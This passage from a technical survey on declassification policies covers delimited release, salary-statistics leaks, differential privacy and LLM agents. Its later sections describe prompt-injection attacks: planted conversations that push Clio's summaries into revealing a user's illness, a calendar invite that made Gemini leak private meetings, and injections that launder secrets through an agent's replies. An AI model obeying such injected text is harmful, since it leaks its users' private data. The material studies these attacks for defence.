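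Laud also gives an automatic analysis for programs that encrypt, which tracks which variables could together reveal the secret. After `x := Enc(k, y)`, which encrypts y under the key k, it records that x and k together may reveal y but that x alone does not. The analysis does not allow programs to decrypt or to treat keys as data, and it must be able to tell at each point which keys are equal. Laud's later work with Varmo Vene, *A Type System for Computationally Secure Information Flow* (2005), presents a type system that can handle keys as ordinary data. Haav and Laud reproduce that type system's decisions in Jif, an extension of Java with information-flow types, by placing all the necessary declassifications inside a single class for keys.

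### A release in a branch that never runs

A limit on computing power does not help with the weakness from the section on average salaries, where delimited release accepted a program that copied out its secret without ever reaching the `declassify`. Sabelfeld and Sands give a version that releases a square:

`if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h, low)`

With this hatch, delimited release requires the program to produce the same public output for the secrets 3 and −3. The program does, so it is accepted, although a reviewer who searches the code for `declassify` finds only a statement that never runs.

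If a programmer deletes the dead branch, the program behaves exactly as before but no longer contains a hatch. Delimited release then amounts to noninterference and rejects the program, since secrets of 2 and 3 produce different outputs, 4 and 9. The policy specified what the program could release, but not where in the code it could do so.

### Four tests for a definition

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for definitions of declassification. Each one amounts to a test:

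- **Semantic consistency.** Replace some code that contains no declassification with code that behaves identically. The verdict must not change.
- **Conservativity.** Take the programs that contain no declassification. The definition must accept exactly those that satisfy noninterference.
- **Monotonicity of release.** Add a declassification to an accepted program. The definition must still accept it.
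- **Non-occlusion.** Add a declassification to a program that leaks something else. The definition must still reject it.

They apply the tests to ten definitions, mostly without proofs. The table lists four of their results, and its last row gives what Askarov and Sabelfeld report for localized delimited release.

| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
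|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitions, as in Cohen's work | passes | passes | does not apply | passes |
| Delimited release | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Relaxed noninterference | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Naive release | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Localized delimited release | passes | passes | fails | passes |

Delimited release fails because of programs like the one with h * h, and relaxed noninterference because of programs like the login routine that subtracts the guess. Sabelfeld and Sands made up naive release to show that the first three principles are not enough. It accepts a program if every two runs either look the same or include one that reaches a `declassify`. The program `l := declassify(0, low); l := h` passes because every run declassifies the number 0 before printing the secret.

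They treat a failure as a warning that needs an explanation, since some policies depend on a program's text by design and cannot satisfy semantic consistency. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, state the first three principles as theorems about their own definition. They argue that nobody can prove the fourth, because a proof would need an independent account of which programs leak.

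Partitions don't solve the problem with hashes either, even though they pass all three tests that apply to them. A partition that groups secrets by the value of a one-to-one function f puts each secret in its own group, so it permits a program to print the secret.

### Fixing the place as well

Localized delimited release, the stricter definition from the section on average salaries, counts a hatch only after a run has reached it. In the program with h * h, no run reaches the hatch, so secrets of 2 and 3 must give the same l. They give 4 and 9, so the program violates the definition.

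Askarov and Sabelfeld have a more realistic example. A company publishes its average salary, and later, perhaps when it goes bankrupt, has to disclose every salary to the authorities. With three employees, an attacker could write:

```
s2 := h2; s3 := h3;
h2 := h1; h3 := h1;
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3)/3, low);
h2 := s2; h3 := s3;
... the company trades for some years ...
l1 := declassify(h1, low);
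l2 := declassify(h2, low);
l3 := declassify(h3, low)
```

The "average" that the program releases is Ana's salary, made public years early. Delimited release accepts the program because all three salaries appear as hatches somewhere in its text. The localized definition counts only the average at the first release, so it rejects the program for the same reason as the earlier attack on the average. Askarov and Sabelfeld say that Mantel and Reinhard's definitions accept the attack because they check what a program releases separately from where it releases it.

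To enforce the localized definition, Sabelfeld and Myers's type system needs only one change, a ban on `declassify` in code that runs under a high condition. Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that every program the modified system accepts satisfies the definition. The ban also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that branches on a secret and stores `declassify(h1, low)` in the same high variable in both branches.

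Besides losing monotonicity, the definition compares low variables at every step, so it rejects `l := h; l := 0`, which ordinary noninterference accepts. One of Mantel and Reinhard's definitions is also not monotonic, since declaring the hatch `h1 + h2` makes the program `h1 := 0` insecure, although the program changes nothing the observer can see. Their second version avoids this by letting a checker disregard hatches, but then two programs that are secure separately may not be secure when combined.

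Nor does the localized definition require the release to happen at the `declassify` statement. It accepts this program:

`s := h; h := 0; l := declassify(h, low); h := s; l := h`

The `declassify` releases 0, and an ordinary assignment then prints the secret. Askarov and Sabelfeld defend accepting this program because they aim to prevent the secret's release before the declassification but allow it at any time afterwards. Their earlier policy, gradual release, rejects the program.

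The localized definition still compares hatches only for equality. In `l := declassify(f(h), low); l := h`, with f one-to-one, two runs with different secrets have different hatch values once the first assignment finishes. The definition then places no requirement on that pair, so it accepts `l := h`, which reveals the password.

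## Repeated statistics and chat-log summaries: releases over many people's records

A company with ten employees publishes its average salary, 52,000. One employee leaves, and the company publishes the average for the remaining nine, 51,000. The ten earned 520,000 in total and the nine earn 459,000, so anyone who reads both figures can work out that the departed employee earned 61,000, provided nobody else's pay changed.

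A program that publishes both figures is:

```
avg10 := declassify((h1 + ... + h10)/10, low);
avg9 := declassify((h1 + ... + h9)/9, low)
```

Unlike the attack that copied Ana's salary into every variable, this program doesn't change the data. Each hatch still has its starting value when the program releases it, so delimited release and its type system both accept the program. Delimited release would even accept a program with these two hatches that printed h10 directly, because the hatches determine its value. The check works correctly, but the policy itself allows the leaver's salary to be released.

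The fault is harder to spot when two separate programs publish the averages, perhaps months apart. Each program declares one average and passes, and a reviewer who sees only one program will find nothing wrong. To catch the fault, someone has to keep a list of everything the company has already published. Rounding helps a little. If the company rounds both averages to the nearest 1,000, the leaver's salary could be anything from 51,500 to 70,500. A minimum group size doesn't help, since exact averages over 10,000 and 9,999 people still reveal the missing person's salary.

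### Working out what several hatches reveal together

Delimited release compares only memories that agree on every hatch, so two memories belong to the same group under a combined policy exactly when every hatch puts them in the same group. Sabelfeld and Sands express this as a single relation. Adding a hatch can therefore split a group but cannot merge two groups.

As before, Ana, Ben and Cleo each earn a whole number of thousands from 1 to 5. If their average is 3, there are 19 possible pay lists. Suppose the company also publishes the average for Ana and Ben, which is also 3. Ana and Ben then earn 6 between them, which leaves five pay lists, and Cleo earns 3 in all five. The first average divides all 125 lists into 13 groups, the second divides them into 9, and the two together divide them into 45. Cleo's salary is the same throughout each of the 45 groups. Counting the remaining lists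 would miss this, because five lists are still possible even though Cleo's salary is known exactly.

A policy writer can test for this before publication, using ordinary algebra for averages and totals. Each statistic becomes a row with a 1 for every person it includes and a 0 for everyone else. Assuming salaries could be any number, the statistics determine someone's salary if and only if the rows can be scaled and added to give a row with a 1 for that person and 0 everywhere else. Subtracting the row for the nine from the row for the ten gives such a row for the leaver.

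The test has to cover all the statistics at once. Suppose the company publishes three totals, one for each pair of employees:

| Statistic | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Ana and Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Two of these rows aren't enough to work out what any one person earns. With all three, you can add the first and third totals, subtract the second and halve the result to find that Ana earns 2. It follows that Ben earns 4 and Cleo earns 3.

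The algebra can miss cases where the range of possible salaries reveals something. For example, if the maximum salary is 5, an average of 5 shows that everyone earns 5. Self-composition can test the policy more exactly. You can declare the hatches you plan to publish, then check the program `l := h3`, which prints Cleo's salary. If the program passes, the hatches always determine that salary.

If the payroll office runs such tests on the real salaries and withholds only the figures that would expose someone, a refusal can itself be informative. If it refused to publish the three-person average whenever that average would reveal somebody's exact salary, it would refuse only when all three earned 1 or all three earned 5. Anyone who knew the rule would learn this from the refusal, so the decision to publish should not depend on the salaries.

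### An observer who knows the other salaries

All of this assumes an outsider who starts out knowing none of the salaries. A manager who already knows nine of the ten can work out the tenth from one average. With h1 to h9 low, each value of h10 gives a different average, so delimited release allows her to learn h10. Nine colleagues who compare payslips can do the same, and if only five compare them, they learn the average of the other five.

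A policy writer can repeat the test for each observer by marking as low the salaries that observer knows. But nobody at the payroll office has a full list of what other people know.

### Policies over several secrets

The labels from the password section attach permitted functions to a single secret, so they cannot express a rule that releases the sum of two secrets but neither secret alone. The nearest label is λx. λy. x + y, where y can be any public value, so a program could add 0 to the secret and print the result. Li and Zdancewic describe the same problem with encryption, where a policy that takes the key as a public input lets an attacker supply their own key.

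The extended system lets a policy mention other secrets by name. For two secrets s1 and s2, the label on s1 is {λx. x + s2} and the label on s2 is {λx. s1 + x}. Applying either function to the secret it labels gives s1 + s2, which then counts as public.

The type system must check that the number a program adds to s1 is s2. Otherwise a program could add s1 to itself and release twice the secret. Li and Zdancewic therefore also give each value an integrity label, which records where the value came from and what the program has done to it.

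Separate labels can also contradict each other. If a programmer labels s1 as above but leaves s2 fully secret, one label permits the sum and the other forbids it. The safe choice is to follow the stricter label, which blocks a release that the programmer wanted. Li and Zdancewic avoid the problem by having the programmer write one list for the whole program, such as:

- s1 mod 2
- λx. s2 = x
- (s1 + s2) mod 8

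The system then derives a label for each secret by replacing its name with the input of a function.

| Secret | Derived label |
|---|---|
| s1 | λx. x mod 2 and λx. (x + s2) mod 8 |
| s2 | λy. λx. y = x and λx. (s1 + x) mod 8 |

When a program computes s1 + s2, the type system can start from either secret's label and reach the same remaining policy, λx. x mod 8. The security theorem also becomes simpler, since a program complies if you can rewrite it as a function f that mentions no secrets and receives only items from the list.

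A policy can have consistent labels and still not be sensible. If the two company averages are on the list, a program may publish both. It may also publish 10 times the first minus 9 times the second, which is the leaver's salary, because f may do any arithmetic on what it receives. A program that prints the salary directly fails, just as the login routine that subtracted the guess failed. Li and Zdancewic say that their guarantee covers whether a program respects its policies and does not verify the policies themselves.

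### Differential privacy: a bound on each person's influence

Differential privacy starts from the people in the data. It requires a publisher to add randomness to each result, and it limits how far any one person's record can change the probability of what comes out. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard textbook treatment. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs:

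Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε sets the largest permitted ratio between the two probabilities, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions and can be 0.

The coin-tossing survey from the section on the electronic wallet is a simple example. It publishes either a person's true answer or a random yes or no. The published answer is yes with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes, and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

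Suppose every salary at the company is between 0 and 100,000. Changing one of ten salaries then moves the average by at most 10,000. The publisher adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), with b set to 10,000. Moving the average by 10,000 changes the density of the published value at any point by a factor of at most e, so ε is 1.

The noise has an average size of 10,000, so the company might announce 45,000 or 60,000 instead of 52,000. For the nine who remain, one salary can move the average by 11,111, so b must be 11,111. Someone who tries the subtraction multiplies the noise along with the averages, and their estimate of the leaver's salary has a standard deviation of 200,000, which makes it useless for finding a salary of 61,000. With so few employees, the noisy average is not much use to anyone else either. With 10,000 employees, b falls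 to 10 and the published average is almost exact.

Repeated releases weaken the privacy guarantee at a known rate. The nine who stayed are in both averages, so their total ε is at most 1 + 1 = 2. After twelve monthly averages it could be 12, and a limit of e¹², about 163,000, guarantees very little. Publishers therefore set a maximum total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop releasing statistics when they reach it. They can add up the ε values without working out how the statistics overlap.

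The bound also holds whatever the observer already knows. Suppose the manager who knows nine salaries thinks that the tenth is equally likely to be 41,000 or 61,000. After one release with ε = 1, she can be at most about 73% sure of either figure. Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole group. If a large survey shows that almost every welder in a region earns about 60,000, readers learn something about each welder there, including those who refused to take part.

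Each approach answers its own question about the two averages.

| Approach | Question it answers | Publishing both exact averages |
|---|---|---|
| Delimited release | Does the program reveal anything beyond the declared facts? | accepts |
| Relaxed noninterference | Does the program use secrets only through the declared functions? | accepts |
| Overlapping the hatches' groups | What do the declared facts reveal together? | shows that they fix the leaver's salary |
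| Differential privacy | How much can one person's record affect what comes out? | rejects, as it would one exact average alone |

The approaches can be used together. Adding noise with b = 10,000 protects Ana only if her salary has a weight of one tenth in the average. If a program first copies her salary into all ten variables, changing it can move the result by 100,000, and the permitted ratio grows from e to e¹⁰, about 22,000. A publisher can declare the noisy average as an escape hatch, treating the noise as a high variable. Delimited release then rejects the copying program, as it did without the noise.

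### Clio's summaries of conversations

Companies that run AI assistants hold millions of private conversations. They want to know what people use the assistants for, and they sometimes publish what they find. The published result is usually text, and no programmer has written an escape hatch for it.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. Software groups similar answers into clusters. A second model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short summary. Analysts see the titles, summaries and cluster sizes, but not the conversations.

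Tamkin and colleagues say that rich textual descriptions make it difficult to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy. They rely on four safeguards:

1. The prompt for the first model tells it to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The prompt for the model that writes cluster summaries repeats the instruction about private information.
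4. Another model reads the finished summaries and removes any cluster that contains private information.

The Clio paper defines private information broadly, to include anything that identifies a 100-person village or a 15-person business. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the final summaries contained no private information that the evaluation could detect. The paper acknowledges that the safeguards could still fail, particularly if the same weakness affects several at once. That is a serious possibility because three of the four depend on a language model following instructions. Anthropic applies the threshold and the final audit only when it uses Clio for research. When it investigates misuse, it switches both off and can trace results to accounts, which only a small number of staff may see.

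Clio's counts raise the same problem as the averages. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio withholds the count for high frustration because it is too small, but readers can subtract the other two counts from 100 to get 1. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

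### Summaries that quote their sources

The simplest way a summary can leak information is by copying it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting unique strings, called canaries, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and searching the published summaries for them. The strings included invented email addresses and phone numbers, and each conversation had a 60% chance of receiving some. One of the summarisation methods quoted examples from each cluster.

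Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (planted strings), 50 leaked at least one, or 96%. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, or 2.8%, because a summary quotes only a few conversations, but one quotation is enough to expose somebody.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and masked any text that matched patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. No canaries came out, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The absence of canaries is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the masking patterns matched strings that looked like them. Mehta applied the two measures only together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. The test also used no language model to write summaries, so it cannot show how often a system like Clio would copy or paraphrase private information.

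### Planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests Clio against an attacker who adds conversations to the data to learn one user's illness from the published summaries. The planted conversations resemble the user's so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. They also contain prompt injections, text that the models follow as an instruction to repeat what Clio should leave out.

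The planted conversations also defeat the minimum cluster size. A cluster of 50 might hold one real conversation and 49 that the attacker wrote, leaving the attacker in the same position as the manager who knows every salary except one. Anthropic says in its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". Counting accounts doesn't ensure this, because one person may control several of them.

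Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio rather than the live system. They mixed 1,000 real conversations from the public dataset WildChat with 100 synthetic medical conversations, which were the targets. Each target mentioned a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the age, the gender, one symptom and a list of possible diseases, as well as which models the system used and its minimum cluster size. As a baseline, the researchers asked a strong language model to guess the disease from the same personal details without seeing any summaries, and it was right 22% of the time.

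They tried four families of models in Clio's place. In one version of the attack, the attacker always names a disease, using the baseline guess when the summaries don't help. In the other, the attacker answers only when a summary supplies the disease.

| Models running Clio | Disease survived the first safeguard | Always answers: correct | Answers only when sure: share of targets | Of those answers, correct | Baseline on the same targets |
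|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 39% | 37% | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA | 51% | 37% | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Claude | 49% | 34% | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a success rate of up to 65%, comes from the Qwen models. The Claude results are the closest to the real system because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, although Annamalai and colleagues had to use a later model in place of one that was no longer available. With Claude, the attack gave a confident answer for about one target in six, and all of those answers were correct. Using a language model to read the summaries raised the success rate of the version that always answers from 34% to 39% for Claude and from 71% to 81% for Qwen.

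The attack gets weaker as the data grows, because the planted conversations land in the target's cluster less often. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack gave a sure answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, or only two of 100 targets. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of users is a serious breach, since a privacy guarantee should cover every user. A guarantee in the style of differential privacy does cover everyone, but Clio's makers never claimed to offer one.

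The targets were synthetic, and each conversation centered on medical facts, so the rates may not carry over to real users. In a smaller trial, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 coding conversations. Each of those conversations included a request that the key appear exactly as written, which made the key more likely to get past the first safeguard.

### Defences and Anthropic's response

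Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's fourth safeguard, a model that audits finished summaries, separately from their main experiments. They collected 163 summaries from four sets of runs, all of which had revealed a disease to the attacker. The auditor flagged none of them, and a stronger model did no better. More than half received the top privacy score. The auditor's stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or locations and that age and gender were common demographic details. It assessed each detail separately, but the attacker combined them to recognise one person.

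They also tested a system with a formal guarantee. *Urania* (2025) presents what it calls the first differentially private pipeline for summarising conversations. It adds noise when choosing keywords for each cluster, and a model writes the summary from those keywords. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, in which the model receives only public keywords and a noisy cluster size. Since the model never sees the conversations, its output cannot weaken the guarantee, and an instruction planted in a conversation has no direct way to reach the model.

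Against Urania with Claude models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. The noise can put an unrelated disease in a summary, so the attacker can no longer trust it. With Qwen models and ε = 50, every answer was still correct. These privacy settings are very weak. At ε = 25, differential privacy allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal bound explains little of the improvement, which was measured only against this particular attack. Annamalai and colleagues chose such values to allow a comparison with Clio, and they note that Urania's summaries become noticeably less useful even at weak settings. Urania protects single conversations, so a user who returns to the same subject many times gets less protection.

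When Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a wider use of the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic published the resulting summaries and counts.

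Anthropic also did not hire an attacker to plant conversations, but it did commission an audit of the summaries before publishing them. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks with the finished summaries and could not identify any user, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In the appendix, Anthropic discusses planted conversations separately and calls the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know the research question or the dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, the minimum cluster size, and both automated and human review.

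Sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker needs to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious groups already send assistants very large numbers of conversations, and that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design beforehand. Anthropic's threat model covers a stranger who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not one person who does both.

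Human review is a weaker defense than it appears. Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack whose summaries look harmless to a reader, and it succeeded almost as often as the original with Claude models. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would require an attacker to plant chats from proportionally more accounts.

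## Meeting reply: judging what an LLM agent sends by a declared release

Alice uses an agent, a system in which a large language model (LLM) reads data and calls tools on her behalf. She lets it answer meeting requests. When a stranger emails to ask for a meeting, the agent reads her private calendar and sends back her availability. Written as a program, the task is short:

```
c := read(calendar);
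m := read(inbox);
if request(m) then send(c) else skip
```

The calendar c is high, the email m is low because the stranger wrote it, and the stranger sees whatever the program sends them. The program fails noninterference because different calendars can produce different replies to the same request. With c as its escape hatch, it satisfies delimited release. But these three lines leave out the model, which has to read the email to decide whether it is a meeting request and may follow instructions the stranger put there.

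SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the security firm Miggo found a weakness of this kind in Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule, and Gemini read the planted entry along with the others. Gemini then created a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings, which the attacker could see in some company calendars. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* reports that the victim saw only a harmless answer, such as "it's a free time slot".

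### Injected text as a laundering attack

The attack on the average salary left the escape hatch alone and changed the data underneath it. A prompt injection can do the same to an agent's reply. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives an example called Poisoned Variable, in which an agent reads a secret and a stranger's email and then sends the email back to the stranger. The injected instruction adds one step, the third line here:

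```
s := read(secret);
m := read(inbox);
m := s;
send(m)
```

The agent makes exactly the call its task requires, to the right person, but the message now contains the secret. A guard that checks only which tools the agent uses would not detect the leak. The assignment `m := s` corresponds to `h2 := h1` in the salary attack.

In the earlier cases the attacker wrote all or part of the program. Here Alice's side writes the program, and the stranger supplies only low data, which changes what the program does because a model interprets it. The type system for delimited release compares the variables that a program updates with those it declassifies, so it fails here because nobody can list the variables that a model's answer depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that when a model reads data from several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output is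 as secret as all of them together. By that rule every reply from Alice's agent is high, even "Thanks, I'll get back to you".

The definition of delimited release still applies, because it concerns only what the stranger sees. It covers both injections that change the data in a planned message and injections that make the agent send an extra message.

### An agent and its obedient twin

Dongol studies agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner turns Alice's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside. The model carries out the steps that need language, such as summarising an email. A runtime monitor allows or denies each tool call and each attempt to read outside content.

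The framework assumes a worst-case model, within limits. The model may follow any text it has read as an instruction, at any moment on a schedule fixed in advance, and the instruction can use everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. In the basic version, following an instruction means making one extra tool call. The attacker writes the untrusted content and sees the calls that the monitor allows on certain tools, such as email sent to the attacker's address. The attacker cannot tamper with the planner, the monitor or the trusted inputs. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations does not count as a trusted input, so these assumptions exclude the arrangement that Miggo exploited.

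Relative security compares this agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys outside text. Write O(s, a) for what the stranger sees from the real agent when the secrets are s and the stranger's emails are a, and V(s, a) for what the stranger sees from the reference. Leaving aside some conditions on which runs are comparable, the agent is relatively secure if:

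For all s, s′ and a, if O(s, a) ≠ O(s′, a), then V(s, b) ≠ V(s′, b) for some b.

So if an email a containing an injection lets the stranger tell two secrets apart, some email b, not necessarily a, must let the stranger tell the same two secrets apart when the model ignores injections.

Suppose the stranger's message is "send your calendar", which is not a meeting request, and the agent obeys. The reference agent would ignore that message, but it would answer a genuine meeting request with the calendar, so the stranger learns nothing that a meeting request would not have revealed. Relative security therefore accepts the agent in this example, which Dongol calls Meeting Reply. In a second example, Reset Code, the agent's memory also holds a private reset code left over from another task, and the injected text contains a request to include it. Relative security rejects this agent because no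 email makes the reference agent send the code.

### Five definitions and three agents

Dongol also judges both agents, and a third called Tagged Branch, by four older definitions. Tagged Branch uses two models. One plans and never sees outside content, while the other reads that content but has no tools and only answers questions. The system tags each value as private or public, and a monitor blocks private values from being sent. The plan gives the second model a question, Alice's private notes and the stranger's email, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Without an injection, the answer depends only on the email, but an injection can make it 1 exactly when the notes contain 1.

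| Definition | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Tagged Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Delimited release | accepts if the policy releases the calendar | rejects under the task's policy | rejects under the task's policy |
| Robust declassification | rejects unless the plan's test is endorsed | rejects | rejects unless the test is endorsed |
| Explicit secrecy | rejects | rejects | accepts |
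| Relative security | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The delimited-release verdicts follow from comparing pairs of runs. Meeting Reply with the hatch c satisfies the definition because any two runs that agree on the stranger's email and the calendar send the same message, whether or not the model obeys. Reset Code with the same hatch violates it because two runs with the same calendar and email but different reset codes, 4471 and 9020, send different messages. Declaring the reset code as a second hatch would make the program satisfy the definition. Tagged Branch has no hatch because the task gives no reason to release anything about the notes. It violates the definition because notes of 1 and 2 produce the messages 1 and 0. A looser policy with the hatch `notes = 1` would permit this.

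The condition on Meeting Reply matters more than its place in the table suggests. The hatch c permits the release of the calendar to anyone who writes anything. A more careful policy would follow the example of the software key:

`if request(m) then c else 0`

For the email "send your calendar", this hatch is 0 whatever the calendar contains, so two runs with different calendars must look the same to the stranger. The agent sends the calendar in both runs, so delimited release rejects the agent. Relative security still accepts it, because it allows the comparison with a different email. Dongol acknowledges that the agent goes beyond what Alice authorised. Whether that is a fault depends on why she limited the release to meeting requests. The limit protects very little if anyone can send a meeting request, but it may protect a lot if the request has to come from a colleague's address.

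Robust declassification, which restricts an attacker's influence over releases, rejects even the honest plan in Meeting Reply, because the stranger's email decides whether the calendar is sent. The plan passes only if someone endorses the test, which means treating the untrusted email as trusted for that one purpose. Explicit secrecy checks only whether secret data is copied into an output. Tagged Branch passes because it sends only the public constants 1 and 0, just as `if h > 0 then l := 1` passes because no statement in it copies h.

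Relative security takes its policy from the plan, so changing the plan or the monitor can have odd consequences. Suppose a plan emails a secret to the stranger by design, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address containing the same secret. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent, a well-behaved copy, reveals the secret too. If the monitor then withdraws permission to send email, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the same injection becomes a violation, although the stranger learns no more than before. Delimited release judges an agent against the declared hatches, so the result does not depend on what a reference agent would do.

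### What the proofs cover

Dongol formalised the theory and 25 example agents in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, Isabelle checked every proof, and Dongol reports comparing each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version. The proofs establish the relative-security verdicts. The paper gives brief conditions but no proofs for the verdicts under the other four definitions.

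By one theorem, if the reference agent satisfies delimited release with a hatch δ computed from the secrets, and the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent also satisfies delimited release with δ. Otherwise, the stranger could tell apart two secrets with the same δ, and by relative security some email would tell them apart for the reference agent, which delimited release forbids. A reviewer can therefore check the declared release on the plan alone, where no injection can interfere, and rely on a separate proof of relative security to cover the model's misbehaviour.

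That separate proof exists for agents that use a fence. Once the agent first reads outside content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proves that any plan is then relatively secure against injections that add a single call, if the attacker sees only the content and order of messages. But a fence on email doesn't work for Alice, because her agent has to reply after reading the request. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference runs under the same monitor and can't reply either, and even an agent that never does anything satisfies it.

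Other monitors let the agent reply, with varying success:

- **One message per run.** The injection can use up the allowance first. In one example the agent sends the reset code, and the monitor then blocks the planned reply with the calendar.
- **Alice approves the next message.** The injection can act between her approval and the planned reply, and the monitor lets the private data through.
- **Alice approves the exact text.** Only that text can go out, so the agent is relatively secure. An attacker who times the reply can still learn whether some private value equals the approved text, because an injected copy goes out one step early.

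The verdict on Meeting Reply is narrower than the theorem about fences because it covers only the injection "send your calendar". Reset Code shows how a different injection can succeed once the agent holds another secret. Dongol leaves out agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. The framework also does not cover tools whose answer depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

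### "Free on Tuesday at 3?"

Alice would probably not want strangers to have her whole calendar. Suppose a stranger asks whether she is free on Tuesday at 3, and the policy's only escape hatch is `free(c, Tue 3)`, which is true or false for her calendar `c`. Any two calendars that agree on whether she is free then must produce the same reply to the same email.

| What the agent sends | Delimited release | Why |
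|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if she is free then, "No" if not | accepts | the reply depends only on the hatch |
| The same acknowledgement to everyone | accepts | the reply reveals nothing |
| "No, she has a hospital appointment" | rejects | two calendars can be busy then for different reasons |
| "No, but Wednesday at 10 works" | rejects | two calendars can both be busy on Tuesday at 3 and differ on Wednesday |
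| Tuesday's busy hours | rejects | two calendars can agree at 3 and differ at 11 |
| The whole calendar, after an injection | rejects | two calendars can agree at 3 and differ elsewhere |

Delimited release also rules out a subtler injection. Suppose the stranger's text makes the agent overwrite the Tuesday entry with "busy" if the calendar mentions a hospital anywhere in the week, and leave it free otherwise. The reply is still only "Yes" or "No", and it reports the current value of `free(c, Tue 3)`. But two calendars that both start out free on Tuesday at 3 give different replies if only one has a hospital visit on Friday, so the agent violates delimited release.

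The fourth row shows the drawback. A good assistant would offer another time, but the hatch forbids it. A policy writer could add a hatch for the first free hour in the week, but that would reveal Alice's availability for more than one hour. If Alice works from 9 to 5 and her first free hour is Wednesday at 10, a stranger who knows the rule learns that she is busy for all 17 working hours before it.

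Nobody knows in advance which hour a stranger will ask about, so a reusable policy needs the hatch `free(c, slot(m))`, where `slot(m)` is the hour named in the email. As with password guesses, the agent then needs a separate limit on the number of questions, because 40 emails can reveal every free hour in a week of five eight-hour days.

Delimited release and relative security give different results for this hatch. Suppose the stranger's email asks about Tuesday at 3 and contains an injection that makes the agent send the free and busy hours for the whole week. Two calendars that differ only on Wednesday at 10 give the hatch the same value but produce different messages, so delimited release rejects the agent. Relative security accepts it, because the reference agent would distinguish the two calendars if the stranger asked about Wednesday at 10. Any two different weeks differ in some hour,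 so plain relative security permits the agent to reveal all 40 answers at once.

Dongol makes this point with a secret and a guess, and offers a stricter version called uniform relative security. It requires the reference's email to be a function of the stranger's email alone, chosen without looking at the secrets. If the function picks Monday at 9, the reference gives the same answer for the two calendars that differ only on Wednesday at 10. The real agent gives different answers, so the uniform version rejects the agent. The theorem that transfers a hatch from the reference to the real agent does not help here because it allows only hatches that depend on the secrets and not on the email.

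### One calendar, several right answers

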